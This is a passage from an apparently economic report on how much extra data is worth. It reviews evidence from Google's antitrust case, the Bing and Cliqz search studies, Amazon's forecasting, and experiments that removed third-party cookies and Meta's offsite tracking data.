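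Oracle's business in audience segments shrank, but some of it moved elsewhere. AdExchanger expected the onboarding company LiveRamp to gain customers, and Experian launched a competing service around the time of Oracle's announcement. A decline at one seller, even the biggest, does not show that brokers as a whole were selling less.

Brokers already had other kinds of customer when advertising became harder. Identity checks and fraud detection brought in 42% of the revenue that the FTC counted for 2012, and Open Society Foundations' *Data Brokers in an Open Society* (2016) describes an industry that sold to both companies and governments. These customers may give a broker more reason to collect data than advertisers do. An advertiser can ignore people it knows nothing about, but a bank may need to check anyone who applies for an account. A broker that serves banks therefore gains from holding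 old and new records on the entire population.

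## Measurements of what extra data adds in search, forecasting and recommendation

Only a company that runs a search engine or an online shop can see how its own predictions change as its data grows, whereas anyone can buy a data broker's labels and check them. A few search and shopping companies have let researchers study these changes, and Google had to explain under oath in an antitrust case how it uses its records. The results are the closest evidence available to a direct measurement of the marginal return on data. Most concern search results and sales forecasts, not predictions of ad clicks, so they are better evidence about accuracy than about advertising revenue.

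### What Google's witnesses said about its data

In 2020 the US Justice Department sued Google over its payments to Apple and other companies to make Google the default search engine on their products. The US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The opinion is also a detailed public account of how Google uses click-and-query data, which records what people typed and which results they chose. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its US rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices.

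Google uses this data to decide which websites to revisit often, recognise misspellings and rank results. One of its ranking systems, Navboost, records which pages people clicked after each query. If most people who type a certain query skip the first result and choose the third, Navboost can move the third one up.

Until 2017 Google trained Navboost on 18 months of clicks, and since then it has used 13. The oldest five months, more than a quarter of the data, were probably no longer improving the results much, or Google would have kept them. But the ruling gives no reason for the change, and those clicks may have stopped helping because they were out of date, not because Google had enough data. The remaining 13 months is still a huge amount of data, which Bing, Microsoft's search engine, would need more than 17 years to collect.

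The witnesses agreed that extra data brings diminishing returns. Pandu Nayak of Google testified that each additional piece of data is worth less than the one before, but that the total value "continues to increase a little bit". The computer scientist Douglas Oard also testified, describing a "sweet spot" beyond which keeping more data would cost more than it was worth, and said that Google had not yet reached it. The judge found that the point where diminishing returns set in was "far from established", and that data keeps some value beyond that point.

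The evidence that Google has not reached this point is partly circular. The judge found that the data was worth more than it cost to store, relying on testimony that Google would not otherwise keep it. But companies also keep data out of habit or because it might be useful later. The judge's findings on data include no estimate of what an extra month of clicks earns.

Google has also learned to do more with less data. Some of its older ranking systems, which memorise what people clicked, learned from as many as a trillion examples. Newer systems, such as RankBrain and RankBERT, needed only about a billion. They learn how language works, so they can handle queries that few people have typed before. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, testified that Google designed them "to fill holes" in its click data.

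The newer systems have not replaced Navboost, and older systems still do better at some tasks, such as keeping results fresh. The judge found that AI had not yet materially reduced the need for user data. Still, the thousandfold difference in training examples shows that how much data a company needs depends heavily on its methods.

### What Bing would gain from Google's data

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) used Bing's internal logs to measure how search results improve with data. It measured quality by the share of searches in which people clicked the top result. The study picked 43,991 queries that Bing had no record of in the previous year and followed each one for a year as people began to search for it. Comparing popular queries with rare ones would not have isolated the effect of data, because many popular queries are easy however much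 data the search engine has. Someone who types "facebook.com", for example, wants one obvious page.

The people who enter a query can also change over time. Those who look up a news event on the first day may be more likely to click than those who look it up a week later, whatever results Bing shows them. To exclude such changes, the researchers counted only improvements that came from a change in the top result. They estimated how often people would click each top result, then calculated how the estimated rate for the top result changed as Bing recorded more searches for the query.

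The click rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of past searches. According to the fitted formula, each doubling adds about half a percentage point, whether from 10 searches to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. The second doubling takes a thousand times as many searches, so each search adds far less. The formula fitted the measurements well up to about 10,000 searches, with no sign of saturation.

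But the total gain is small. Allcott and colleagues calculated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click rate on the top result from 23.5% to 24.8%, or about one more click per hundred searches.

This estimate depends on the assumption that more data affects clicks only through the results Bing shows and their order. If Bing also used the data on a query to improve how the page looks, the method would miss that gain. The researchers also had to extend a curve based on new queries to cover much more popular ones. Their main calculation ignores what Bing can learn about one query from another, although a version that includes this gave similar results. They call this part "more speculative" than the rest. Microsoft supplied the data, three of the five authors had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had been a litigation consultant for Google.

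Even if more data improves search results, the improvement may not attract many users. In a field experiment with 2,354 desktop computer users, Allcott and colleagues paid some Google users to switch to Bing and reversed the order of Bing's results for part of this group. People noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share of their searches fell by only about 3.4 percentage points. The sample was too small to rule out either no effect or a loss of nine points.

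A simulation then combined the two findings. Giving Bing all of Google's click-and-query data left Google's share of the US desktop market unchanged at 88.9%. The data feedback loop was also very weak, adding only about 1% to the effect of other changes that moved users to Bing, such as a new default setting.

Google's own experiments also suggested that a significant drop in quality "would not result in a significant loss of revenues", according to the 2024 ruling quoted by Allcott and colleagues. This supports Doctorow's argument that a dominant company can profit because its customers lack alternatives, even if its predictions are no longer much better than anyone else's. It also suggests a weaker link between accuracy and revenue for Google's unpaid search results. Accuracy could matter much more in its ad auctions, where forecasts directly determine which ad appears and what the advertiser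 pays.

### An experiment on a small search engine

Data appears more valuable in an experiment on Cliqz, a small search engine based in Munich. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) persuaded the company to run the same algorithm with twelve different amounts of data, from 0.1% of its records of past searches to all of them. Cliqz produced results for 5,000 queries with each amount in April 2020. Two research assistants and several hundred online workers then rated the results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

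The researchers divided the queries into five groups by popularity. The last column of the table shows whether the ratings were still rising when Cliqz used all its data.

| Group of queries | Average searches per week | Share of traffic | Still improving at 100% of the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | Barely |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | Barely |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | Barely |
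| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Yes |
| Rarest 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Yes |

For the three most popular groups of queries, about 20% of the data was enough to reach nearly Cliqz's best quality. The other two groups made up 74% of the traffic, and for these queries more data would still have helped. They also accounted for most of the gap between Cliqz and its larger rivals. The raters thought its results were about as good as Google's and Bing's on popular queries but much worse on rare ones.

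An earlier version of the study, *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2022), reports that Cliqz returned no results for 3% of the rated queries when it used all its data, and for half of them when it used 1% of it. A few more records can therefore be enough for a search engine to return useful results for a rare query instead of none.

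The way Cliqz reduced its data may exaggerate how much extra data helps with rare queries. To simulate having half as much data, it halved the number of past clicks on each page and rounded down, so every page with a single click lost it. If Cliqz had instead deleted half its records at random, about half of those pages would have kept their click.

Klein and colleagues point out two biases in the other direction. Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller collections, and retraining would probably have made the results even worse. The method also left out the random noise of a smaller sample. It is hard to say which bias is larger, but the comparison with Google and Bing does not depend on the rounding, and Cliqz was weak on rare queries in that comparison too.

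### Why rare searches keep data useful

Bing's small gain is compatible with Cliqz's larger one because Cliqz had much less data. A query that Cliqz saw once a week probably reached Bing far more often, so a few extra records would no longer have improved Bing's results dramatically. The raters' scores fit this explanation, since Bing's results were only somewhat worse for rare queries than for popular ones. Bing would therefore gain much less from Google's data than a search engine with Cliqz's data could gain from Bing's.

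Cliqz's and Bing's results for popular queries may be compatible, even though Cliqz's ratings levelled off at about 20% of its data while clicks on Bing kept rising. Going from 20% of the data to all of it is a fivefold increase, which on Bing's curve would raise the click rate by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points. Cliqz's raters judged about 200 popular queries on a seven-point scale and could easily have missed such a small gain.

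Extra data keeps improving search results mainly because most queries are rare. If everyone typed the same thousand queries, Google would soon learn the best results for all of them, and more clicks would add almost nothing. An expert witness in the Google case compared 3.7 million distinct phrases that people had typed into Google or Bing, and found that 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. Allcott and colleagues report that 38.7% of Bing searches were for queries that people made fewer than 100 times in a year.

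A search engine cannot collect only the rare queries. If one search in a billion is about an obscure illness, the company has to record about 100 billion searches to see that query a hundred times. Nearly all the other records will repeat what it already knows about common queries. A company can therefore have a reason to collect enormous amounts of data even though the average new record is almost worthless.

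This reason weakens as the company grows, because each rarer query matters to fewer people. Better models weaken it further, because a system that understands language can often answer a query nobody has typed before by treating it like a more familiar one, as Google's newer ranking systems do.

### Shorter retention and longer histories

Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, studied changes in how long Yahoo and Bing kept search data and found little evidence that shorter storage made search results less accurate. According to a news report reposted on Slashdot, the changes were Bing's cut from 18 months to 6, Yahoo's cut from 13 months to 3, and Yahoo's later move to 18 months. They judged accuracy by the traffic from the search engines to other websites.

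This result is compatible with the small but lasting gains on Bing. If searches for a query are spread evenly over time, cutting the records from 18 months to 6 leaves a third of them. The curve that Allcott and colleagues fitted implies that this would lower the click rate by 0.6 to 1 percentage point. A change that small would be hard to see in overall web traffic, which rises and falls for many other reasons. Deleting old logs also does not necessarily erase what a ranking system has already learned from them.

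The study does not cover Google, as The Sociable's *Data retention fails to improve search results* (2017) points out, so it cannot show what a much larger search engine would lose. Chiou and Tucker disclose that Google had funded other research by Tucker.

The companies seem to have wanted to keep records longer. Yahoo cited competition as one reason for extending its retention period to 18 months in 2011, according to ClickZ's *Yahoo Flips Decision on Data Retention Time* (2011). Allcott and colleagues report that Bing's retention period was 24 months at the time of their research, although this may not cover the same records as the earlier six-month limit. The companies may have needed old data for something other than ranking results, or valued gains too small for Chiou and Tucker to detect.

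A longer history for each user may help a search engine learn more efficiently from other users. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) found this effect in searches on Yahoo. Suppose someone searches for "jaguar" and clicks on a page about engines. The click alone doesn't show which other users would want that page. If the person's history shows that they often read about cars, the search engine can show the page to other car enthusiasts and keep showing pictures of the animal to everyone else.

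A longer history can therefore make the next user's click more valuable. Schäfer and Sapi warn that studies measuring only one of these kinds of data at a time may underestimate the advantage of having a lot of both. The estimate of what Bing would gain may be too low for this reason, because Allcott and colleagues counted only the number of searches for each query. However, Klein and colleagues cite a German study that found Google tailors its results to a person's region but rarely to the individual. If so, long personal histories may contribute more to choosing ads than to ranking search results.

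### Sales forecasts at Amazon

Amazon's profit depends closely on how accurately it predicts sales of each product. If a forecast is too low, Amazon runs out of stock and loses sales, and if it is too high, Amazon may have to sell the surplus at a discount. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, examined five years of Amazon's weekly forecasts for 36 groups of products, including books, clothes and electronics.

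They distinguished two ways Amazon's data grows. Amazon can accumulate a longer sales history for the same product, or it can sell more products of the same kind and learn from one about another. In theory, the forecast error above an unavoidable minimum should shrink in proportion to 1/√*T* + 1/√*N*, where *T* is the number of weeks of history and *N* is the number of products. Four times as much history would halve the first term but leave the second unchanged.

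The researchers counted how often Amazon's forecasts had a large error, defined as one above a threshold that 30% of forecasts exceeded. The table shows how much the chance of a large error fell for electronics products with longer histories, compared with those that had been on sale for 20 weeks or less. The second column gives the simple comparison, and the third removes improvements that all products shared in a given week.

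| Weeks of sales history | Change in chance of a large error | Change after removing shared improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 21–58 | −5.9 points | −1.7 points |
| 59–99 | −9.8 points | −1.9 points |
| 100–148 | −16.7 points | −3.1 points |
| 149–199 | −26.5 points | −4.7 points |
| 200–278 | −34.2 points | −4.7 points |

The second and third columns differ so much because Amazon improved its forecasting methods while its histories were getting longer. The second column's estimate of the effect of longer histories includes some gains that came from better methods. The third column's estimate probably omits some gains that came from longer histories, because it counts the improvement as a shared change when many products gain a longer history at once. Bajari and colleagues think the true effect lies between the two.

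The paper concludes that longer histories help, but with diminishing returns. The third column supports this, showing no further gain after about 200 weeks. The gains in the second column do not level off, but better methods could explain why they continue.

Except in very small categories, Amazon's forecasts for a product were no better when the company sold thousands of similar ones, and in some versions of the analysis they were slightly worse. One possible reason is that many new products sell nothing at first, so they provide little to learn from. Larger categories may also contain more varied products, which one model cannot fit equally well.

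Amazon's forecasting team told the researchers that it did not train its models on all its available data, and that it saw the growing number of products more as an engineering problem than as a benefit. The study also cites a 2014 article by Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, which suggests that Google used samples of only 0.1% of its data for some decisions. Both companies already had the data they left out, so neither the price of data nor a law explains why they did not use more.

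The kind of data that helped most is also the hardest to acquire quickly, because Amazon has to sell a new product for a year to get a year of sales history. In many categories at least half the products appear or disappear within a year, so Amazon always has items it knows little about. New products therefore keep some data valuable even when Amazon has far more than it needs for older ones, much as rare queries do for a search engine.

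Bajari was Amazon's chief economist, and Amazon employed or paid the other authors. The company had an interest in showing that its size gave it little advantage. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the data is private. However, the authors do not claim their findings apply to Amazon's other uses of data, such as recommending products.

### Search suggestions and recommendations

Recommendation systems narrow a very large number of items down to a few that a person may like. Search suggestions work similarly. As someone types, the system gathers possible completions, ranks them and shows the ones the person is most likely to click.

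Lei, Chen and Sen (2024), in *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, tested the effect of losing an outside source of suggestions. A large Chinese technology company had been combining its own suggestions with those of the country's leading search engine. For 108 days, it withheld the search engine's suggestions from a randomly chosen part of a group of more than 2.3 million users. These users clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often than the rest of the group.

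The loss shrank from between 8% and 9% in the first three weeks to about 4% in the last few. Lei and colleagues found that the loss on queries shrank as the company collected more searches of its own, and they concluded that relying on the leader had slowed the company's learning. A short experiment would have made the leader's suggestions look about twice as valuable as they were after four months.

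The effect on the rest of the search was smaller. The researchers estimated that a 10% fall in clicks on suggestions leads to a 1.85% fall in clicks on the top search result. The average 4.6% loss of clicks on suggestions would reduce clicks on the top result by a little under 1%. That reduction reflects the quality of the leader's algorithms as well as the value of its data.

Personal data seems to matter more for recommendations in online shops. Lei and colleagues describe an experiment in which another team stopped using personal data to recommend products on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba. People engaged less with the recommendations and bought significantly less. The experiment compared using personal data with using none, so it does not show whether a tenth year of someone's purchases would improve recommendations based on the first nine.

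Some predictions about people keep improving as the data grows to very large amounts. Bajari and colleagues cite a study of data from a bank and several online content providers, in which a simple classification method was in some cases still becoming more accurate after 500 million entries. Rare cases may again explain the contrast with Amazon's product categories. Records of individual behaviour contain many unusual combinations of actions, and a small sample would include few examples of each.

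### Estimating the value of data from forecasts

In *The Missing Value of Data*, Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026) tried to estimate what data is worth to the US economy. They could not see what data companies held, so they inferred it from how accurately managers predicted their own companies' revenue. If managers' forecasts were much better than anyone could make from the company's past results, the researchers attributed the difference to private data.

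For the median public company, a forecast from past results alone had an expected squared error of 0.0063, measured relative to revenue. Managers' forecasts had an expected squared error of 0.0018, or 71% less. Both figures leave out shocks nobody could have predicted. A 1% reduction in squared error was associated with a 0.011% rise in gross profit, so the full 71% reduction corresponds to a rise of only about 1.4%.

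The amount of new data companies gained each year, measured this way, roughly doubled between 2003 and 2022, but its value stayed at about $700 per employee for most of the period. Companies already knew more, so the same amount of new data improved their forecasts less. Their knowledge also went out of date quickly, as in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model. The median company lost about 76% of the precision of its forecasts each year and had to replace it with new information.

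Bhutani and colleagues estimate that the new data companies gain each year is worth about 1.5% of GDP. Two assumptions make this estimate much larger. First, they assume that data is worth as much per worker in the rest of the economy as in the public companies they studied. If only those companies had valuable data, the estimate would be about 0.1%. Second, they assume that customers receive lower prices in return for data. They therefore count the data twice, once as an investment that official statistics miss and again because the statistics understate the value of what customers buy. Without the second count, the estimate would be about 0.75%.

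The method captures only data that makes revenue easier to predict. In the example of the hotel and the hostel, a better click forecast doubled the revenue from the same page, but it might not help the search engine's managers predict next year's revenue. Conversely, a company whose customers sign long contracts can forecast its revenue accurately with very little data.

This method can be misleading. Its estimate for 2020 shows almost no new data for the median company because managers' forecasts failed in the pandemic, even though people were doing more of their shopping and work online.

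## Experiments and laws that took data away from advertisers

The value of data is easier to see in advertising than in search or sales forecasting, where better results earn money indirectly. Websites and apps sell each ad at a price, and advertisers usually pay more when they can recognise the viewer. Since 2019, researchers inside and outside Google and Meta have measured the difference by withholding tracking data from some people or some ads. Privacy laws and a change to Apple's phones have also taken data away from whole markets.

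### Why researchers remove data at random

Advertisers cannot track everyone, since some people block cookies or use a browser that blocks them by default. The simplest way to estimate the value of tracking is to compare the price of ads shown to these people with the price of ads shown to everyone else, but the estimate could be wrong because the two groups may differ in other ways.

Suppose advertisers pay $3 per thousand ads to reach wealthy people they can track and $2 to reach wealthy people they can't. For everyone else, the prices are $2 and $1.33. Tracking raises the price by half in both groups. But if all the wealthy people block cookies and nobody else does, a website earns $2 per thousand ads from both tracked and untracked visitors, and tracking appears to be worthless. The same comparison can also overstate the value of tracking. If people who block cookies tend to ignore ads,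 advertisers would pay less for them even if they could track them.

A randomised experiment avoids both errors because it removes cookies from people chosen at random. In a large sample, the groups with and without cookies will have about the same shares of wealthy people and people who ignore ads, so a difference in revenue must come from the cookies. Without an experiment, researchers can adjust only for differences they can see, such as a person's device or location.

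### What websites lose without third-party cookies

*Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue* (Ravichandran and Korula, 2019) reports an experiment at Google, where both researchers worked. For 96 days, Google stopped personalising the ads it showed to a small, random group of people on other companies' websites. Among the 500 publishers (companies that sell ad space on their sites) that earned the most from ads placed by Google, revenue from this group fell by 52% on average and by 64% for the median publisher. News publishers lost an average of 62%. People in the group also clicked to close ads 21% more often.

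Google published these results in August 2019, the month it launched its Privacy Sandbox project. In early 2020, it announced that it would phase out third-party cookies in its Chrome browser, according to *CriteoPrivateAds* (2025). The Sandbox tools would replace them and keep a person's browsing records on their own device. One of the tools, Topics, gave advertisers a few of a person's broad interests, such as hockey or cats. Another, Protected Audience, let a shop advertise on other sites to people who had visited the shop's own site, without revealing who they were.

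The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) worried that the plan would harm Google's competitors, and in 2022 Google promised to test the plan's effects. In January 2024, Chrome switched off third-party cookies for 1% of its users, about 30 million people. Three-quarters of them had the Sandbox tools instead, and a quarter had neither. Another 1% of users kept third-party cookies for comparison.

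Google (2024) reported that without cookies or the Sandbox, publishers using its Ad Manager earned 34% less from automated ad sales, and those using AdSense earned 21% less. With the Sandbox, the losses were 20% and 18%. Publishers could still use what they had recorded about visitors to their own sites. Google described the results as significant progress since 2019. However, the 52% loss from 2019 was an average for 500 top publishers and the later figures cover different groups, so the smaller losses don't prove that publishers had learned to manage without cookies.

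In *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?*, the academics Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi (2025) also used the 2024 experiment. They worked with Raptive, which manages advertising for thousands of websites on subjects such as food, homes and travel, and analysed more than 200 million ad impressions (single showings of an ad) on over 5,000 publishers' sites. Raptive could see everything these publishers earned from an impression, whereas most companies between advertiser and website see only the sales they handle.

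Their 2025 working paper estimated a 29.1% loss of revenue without cookies. The version published in *PNAS* in 2026 estimated a loss of about 35%, and about 66% in the European Union, according to Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?*, which does not explain why the estimate changed. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation helped fund the research.

In both versions, the Sandbox recovered only about 4% of the lost revenue. The Sandbox made ads slower to load, and Johnson estimated in *The Economics of PEAT* that about 3% of them never appeared. An early estimate of the recovered revenue, 11%, left out these missing ads. When the researchers counted them as earning nothing, that estimate fell to about 3%.

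Other companies found losses of a similar size. The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) compares ten tests by advertising companies, academics and a publisher. In all ten, publishers earned less per impression when the Sandbox replaced cookies, and the median loss was 30%.

### What would happen if everyone lost their cookies

These experiments may exaggerate what publishers would lose if cookies disappeared altogether. Suppose advertisers spend $1 million a day to reach a million people, or $1 per person, and 10,000 of those people lose their cookies. Advertisers might spend a third less on each of them and use the $3,333 they save to show more ads to the other 990,000. Revenue from people without cookies would fall by a third in the experiment, although total spending would not change. If all million people lost their cookies, advertisers could not shift their spending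 to people on these websites who were easier to track. They might keep spending the full $1 million there, or they might move some of it to search ads, YouTube or television.

The CMA considered this a problem with the 2024 tests, since only a small fraction of Chrome users took part and advertisers could easily spend their money on the rest. Some ad companies tried to avoid it by spending the same amount on people with and without cookies. That made their results easier to compare but hid some of the publishers' losses. Google told the regulator that its systems handle each opportunity to show an ad largely independently, which would limit how much money moved within its experiment.

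The tests also had faults that could make cookies look less valuable than they are. Some sellers put identifiers back into their ad auctions after Chrome had removed them, for example by recognising a visitor in another way. Ad companies also kept using prediction models trained on years of cookie data, because the experiment was too small to train new ones. Those models would gradually go out of date after a complete ban. The CMA therefore treated the results as only a rough guide to the effects of a ban.

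For a single website, however, the loss in the experiments may be the relevant one. A site that refuses to let ad companies track its visitors competes with sites that allow it, so it could lose a third of its advertising revenue, even if a ban on tracking everywhere would cost websites as a group much less. Each site can therefore be under pressure to allow tracking that brings little or no benefit to the group, like the two shops in the economic models that bought data to take customers from each other.

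Advertisers may also lose much less than the companies that sell them ads. In another part of the 2024 experiment, Johnson and co-authors studied more than 2,000 advertisers that used retargeting, which shows people ads for shops or products they have already looked at. Without cookies or the Sandbox, clicks on these ads fell by 88%, a drop that would make a retargeting company's business collapse. But the advertisers' total purchases and other valuable actions, from all sources, fell by only about 4%. This estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that most of their customers came to them in other ways or would have bought without seeing the ads.

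### Why one study found a loss of only 4%

By contrast, Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019), in *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues*, found that cookies added little to a publisher's revenue. They used data on millions of ads that a large media company sold on its websites in one week. After adjusting for other differences, the company earned only about 4% more from an ad when the visitor had a cookie, or eight cents per thousand ads. They suggested that this might not cover the costs of tracking, such as complying with privacy law.

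The study was observational. Because people without cookies might differ from those with them, Marotta and colleagues used a statistical method that gives more weight to the most comparable cases, but this method cannot correct for differences missing from the data. Ravichandran and Korula also pointed out that cookies can affect some of the variables that researchers adjust for. If a cookie leads an advertiser to buy a larger ad, for example, adjusting for the size of the ad would remove part of the cookie's value.

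The lack of an experiment probably isn't the whole explanation. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (Laub, Miller and Skiera, 2023) made similar statistical adjustments but used data from many publishers and found much larger differences. Its first study covered 42 million ads on the websites of 111 publishers in 2016, and its second 218 million ads in 10,526 apps in 2023. More than 90% of the publishers received lower prices for ads shown to people whom advertisers couldn't track.

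| Study | Method and sample | Fall in revenue or price without tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Marotta and colleagues | Adjusted comparison, one media company | About 4% |
| Laub and colleagues, websites | Adjusted comparison, 111 publishers | 18% |
| Laub and colleagues, apps | Adjusted comparison, 10,526 apps | 23% |
| Google, AdSense | Random removal in 2024 | 21% |
| Google, Ad Manager | Random removal in 2024 | 34% |
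| Gu and colleagues | Random removal in 2024, over 5,000 publishers | 29% in the working paper, about 35% as published |
| Ravichandran and Korula | Random removal in 2019, 500 top publishers | 52% |

Marotta and colleagues found a loss of only 4%, though Laub and colleagues cite it as 8%. Laub and colleagues think the loss was so low because the company studied ran websites on particular subjects, such as fashion or sport. An advertiser of running shoes can reach suitable customers on a page about marathons without knowing anything about its readers. In Laub and colleagues' own data, publishers with a narrow subject or a strong reputation also lost less than general news sites. A loss of 4% may therefore be roughly right for this company. Even in Google's 2019 experiment, a handful of the 500 publishers lost less than 10%.

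The movement of money towards people with cookies doesn't explain the gap. Marotta and colleagues also compared tracked and untracked people when advertisers could choose between them, so any such movement would have raised their estimate too. But because of this movement, none of the figures in the table measures what publishers would lose if nobody had cookies.

Before these studies, economists could not say whether publishers would lose money without tracking. Tracking helps advertisers identify the people they most want to reach, and they will pay more to reach them. But it can also leave fewer advertisers competing for each person, which lowers the auction price, as happened with the better click forecast in the example of the hotel and the hostel. The experiments show that the first effect is larger for most publishers.

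### What Meta's advertisers lose without offsite data

Meta has far more data of its own than an ordinary website does, but it still depends on advertisers to learn about most purchases. These happen on the advertiser's own site or app, and Meta learns of them only if the advertiser has installed Meta's pixel or similar code there. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) tested what advertisers on Facebook and Instagram would lose if Meta could no longer use this information to decide who sees their ads.

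Wernerfelt and colleagues compared targeting with and without purchase data within the same campaigns, because advertisers who ask Meta to find likely buyers may sell different products, or make better ads, than advertisers who ask it to find people likely to click. For a week in late 2021, Meta used 5% of each campaign's audience and budget to show ads to the people it thought most likely to buy, based on the purchases it had recorded so far. It used another 5% to show ads to the people it thought most likely to click, since it can observe clicks without outside data.

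In both groups, Meta withheld the ads from a random tenth of people. Some customers would have bought the product anyway, so the researchers compared this tenth with the rest to count only the extra customers that the ads brought in. They repeated the experiment for 70,909 campaigns from more than 160 countries.

With purchase data, the median campaign gained 26.2 extra customers per $1,000, at a cost of $38.16 each. Without it, the median loss was 6.2 customers per $1,000. Subtracting the median loss from the median gain leaves about 20 customers per $1,000, at $49.93 each, which is 31% more per customer. A typical weekly budget of $1,259 would bring in 25 extra customers instead of 33. Because the 31% figure combines two medians, it is not necessarily the median increase in cost across campaigns.

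About 10% of campaigns would have done better without the purchase data. Wernerfelt and colleagues suggest that Meta's system sometimes found people who were going to buy the product anyway. Predicting that these people will buy is correct, but showing them an ad gains nothing. A more accurate prediction of who will buy can therefore be less valuable to the advertiser than a less accurate one, because the advertiser needs to know who will buy because of the ad.

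The paper concludes that small advertisers suffer more. The median small advertiser lost 17.6 extra customers per $1,000 spent, compared with 3.8 for the median large one. But small advertisers also gained many more customers per dollar to begin with, and they did not lose a larger share of them. By the same method of combining medians, their cost per customer rose by 28%, compared with 39% for large advertisers.

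The experiment probably understates the total value of offsite data, because Meta stopped using purchases as the outcome to predict but could not remove every trace of outside data from the information it used to predict clicks. On the other hand, each advertiser lost the data while its competitors kept it. If they had all lost it, ad prices might have fallen, which would have made up for some of the damage. Two authors worked for Meta during the research. The company could review the paper for confidential information but could not block publication over the results.

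Meta also kept all the data it recorded on its own apps, and losing that too might cost far more. Laub and colleagues report that the value of goods sold fell by 81% in the experiment that withheld personal data from Alibaba's recommendations.

A longer history of each user cannot easily replace the kind of data that Meta lost in the experiment. Meta could not learn from ten years of someone's browsing whether the ad they saw this morning led to a sale. It needs the results of recent ads to learn who is buying a particular product, and it needs new results for each new product. Meta therefore has a reason to keep collecting purchase data for as long as it sells ads, even if it never uses the old data again.

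### Whether a long history adds much to an identifier

Removing a third-party cookie takes away both the identifier and the link to a person's earlier browsing, so a one-third drop in revenue could come from losing either one.

Laub and colleagues tried to separate the value of having an identifier from the value of the browsing history attached to it. They found that most of the value came from having an identifier at all, and that for most publishers the history added little. Even without a history, an identifier lets an advertiser limit how often someone sees the same ad and check whether a person who saw it later bought the product. The history was worth somewhat more to publishers that were larger, had a strong reputation or covered many subjects.

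However, the identifier's estimated value may include the value of some histories that the researchers could not see. An advertiser or ad company that recognises a cookie can look up its own records about that browser, as DoubleClick did in 2000. If a shop pays more to reach someone who left a pair of boots in its online basket yesterday, the extra money would count as part of the identifier's value, although it depends on a record of what the person did.

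The Privacy Sandbox tests suggest that one recent action, such as looking at a shop's boots yesterday, can be worth more to an advertiser than a general profile, such as an interest in fashion. Topics assigned people to some of 469 interests based on the sites they had visited, and shared up to three of them with advertisers. Two ad companies found that using these interests raised revenue per impression by only about 4% compared with choosing ads by the content of the page. Protected Audience, which let shops advertise to their recent visitors, recovered 46% of the lost clicks in the study of retargeting. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Topics data was missing for most opportunities to show an ad, its categories were very broad, and the advertisers in the retargeting study had all chosen retargeting.

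Studies have reached different conclusions about how cookies' value changes with age. Miller and Skiera (2023) found that only about 13% of cookies become more valuable per day as they get older. If a long history greatly improved predictions, we would expect most cookies to gain value as companies learned more about their users. But the 13% is a share of cookies, not of revenue, so age could matter more than this share implies if those cookies were worth many times more than the others.

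An older study by Beales and Eisenach, which Ravichandran and Korula cite, found a larger benefit from older cookies. People without cookies brought in 37.5% less revenue than people with new cookies, and up to 66% less than people with long-lived ones. If both figures are right, a long-lived cookie could be worth about 1.8 times as much as a new one. But the study was not an experiment, and people who keep a cookie for a long time may differ from those who delete theirs or have just bought a new computer.

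The evidence suggests that returns diminish quickly as a company collects a longer history of one person, and much more slowly as it recognises more people. The company therefore has good reason to connect people's phones, laptops and accounts, as Google did in Narnia 2.0, and less reason to keep ten years of browsing. The gains from recognising more people are also limited, because the company will eventually recognise nearly everyone it can show ads to. After that, it would mainly need fresh information about what those people are doing.

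### How Google's plan to remove cookies ended

Google originally planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome in 2022 but repeatedly postponed the change. In July 2024, when it published its test results, it said it would keep the cookies and let people choose whether to allow them. In April 2025, Google announced that it would not introduce a new prompt asking people to choose (Chavez, 2025, *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*). People could still block third-party cookies in Chrome's settings, but they would have to find the setting themselves.

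In *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (October 2025), Chavez said that Google would also retire most of the Sandbox tools, including Topics and Protected Audience, because few companies used them. The CMA released Google from its promises at the same time. According to *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026), Google scheduled the tools' removal from Chrome for July 2026, and 75% of websites still use ordinary third-party cookies that persist after a visit.

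Google's plan is weak evidence that it was willing to give up valuable data. The CMA found some evidence that Google's own services would lose less than other websites, especially its search engine, which can choose ads based on what someone has just typed. YouTube would have lost more than the search engine, about as much as some of the companies that sell ads on other sites. If advertisers had moved their money from those sites to Google Search, Google could have recovered some of its losses, but its rivals could not have.

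It is also hard to say how much the lost revenue contributed to Google's decision to keep cookies. According to Boston University, Gu and colleagues wrote that their findings and those of other studies "informed Google's decision to abandon its plan". Chavez instead mentioned disagreement among publishers, advertisers and regulators, new ways to protect people with AI, and changes in regulation. The CMA's concern about competition had also delayed the plan. These explanations may all be partly true, since publishers and rival ad companies objected largely because they expected to lose money.

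### Privacy law and Apple's prompt

Companies cannot reverse a law as easily as Google reversed its plan. The GDPR, the European privacy law of 2018, led many websites to ask visitors for permission to track them. Laub and colleagues describe a study in which Wang and co-authors examined one of the 50 largest US publishers. The publisher earned 5.7% less per click because of the law. The loss was largest for travel and financial services ads, and smaller when an ad matched the specific topic of the page.

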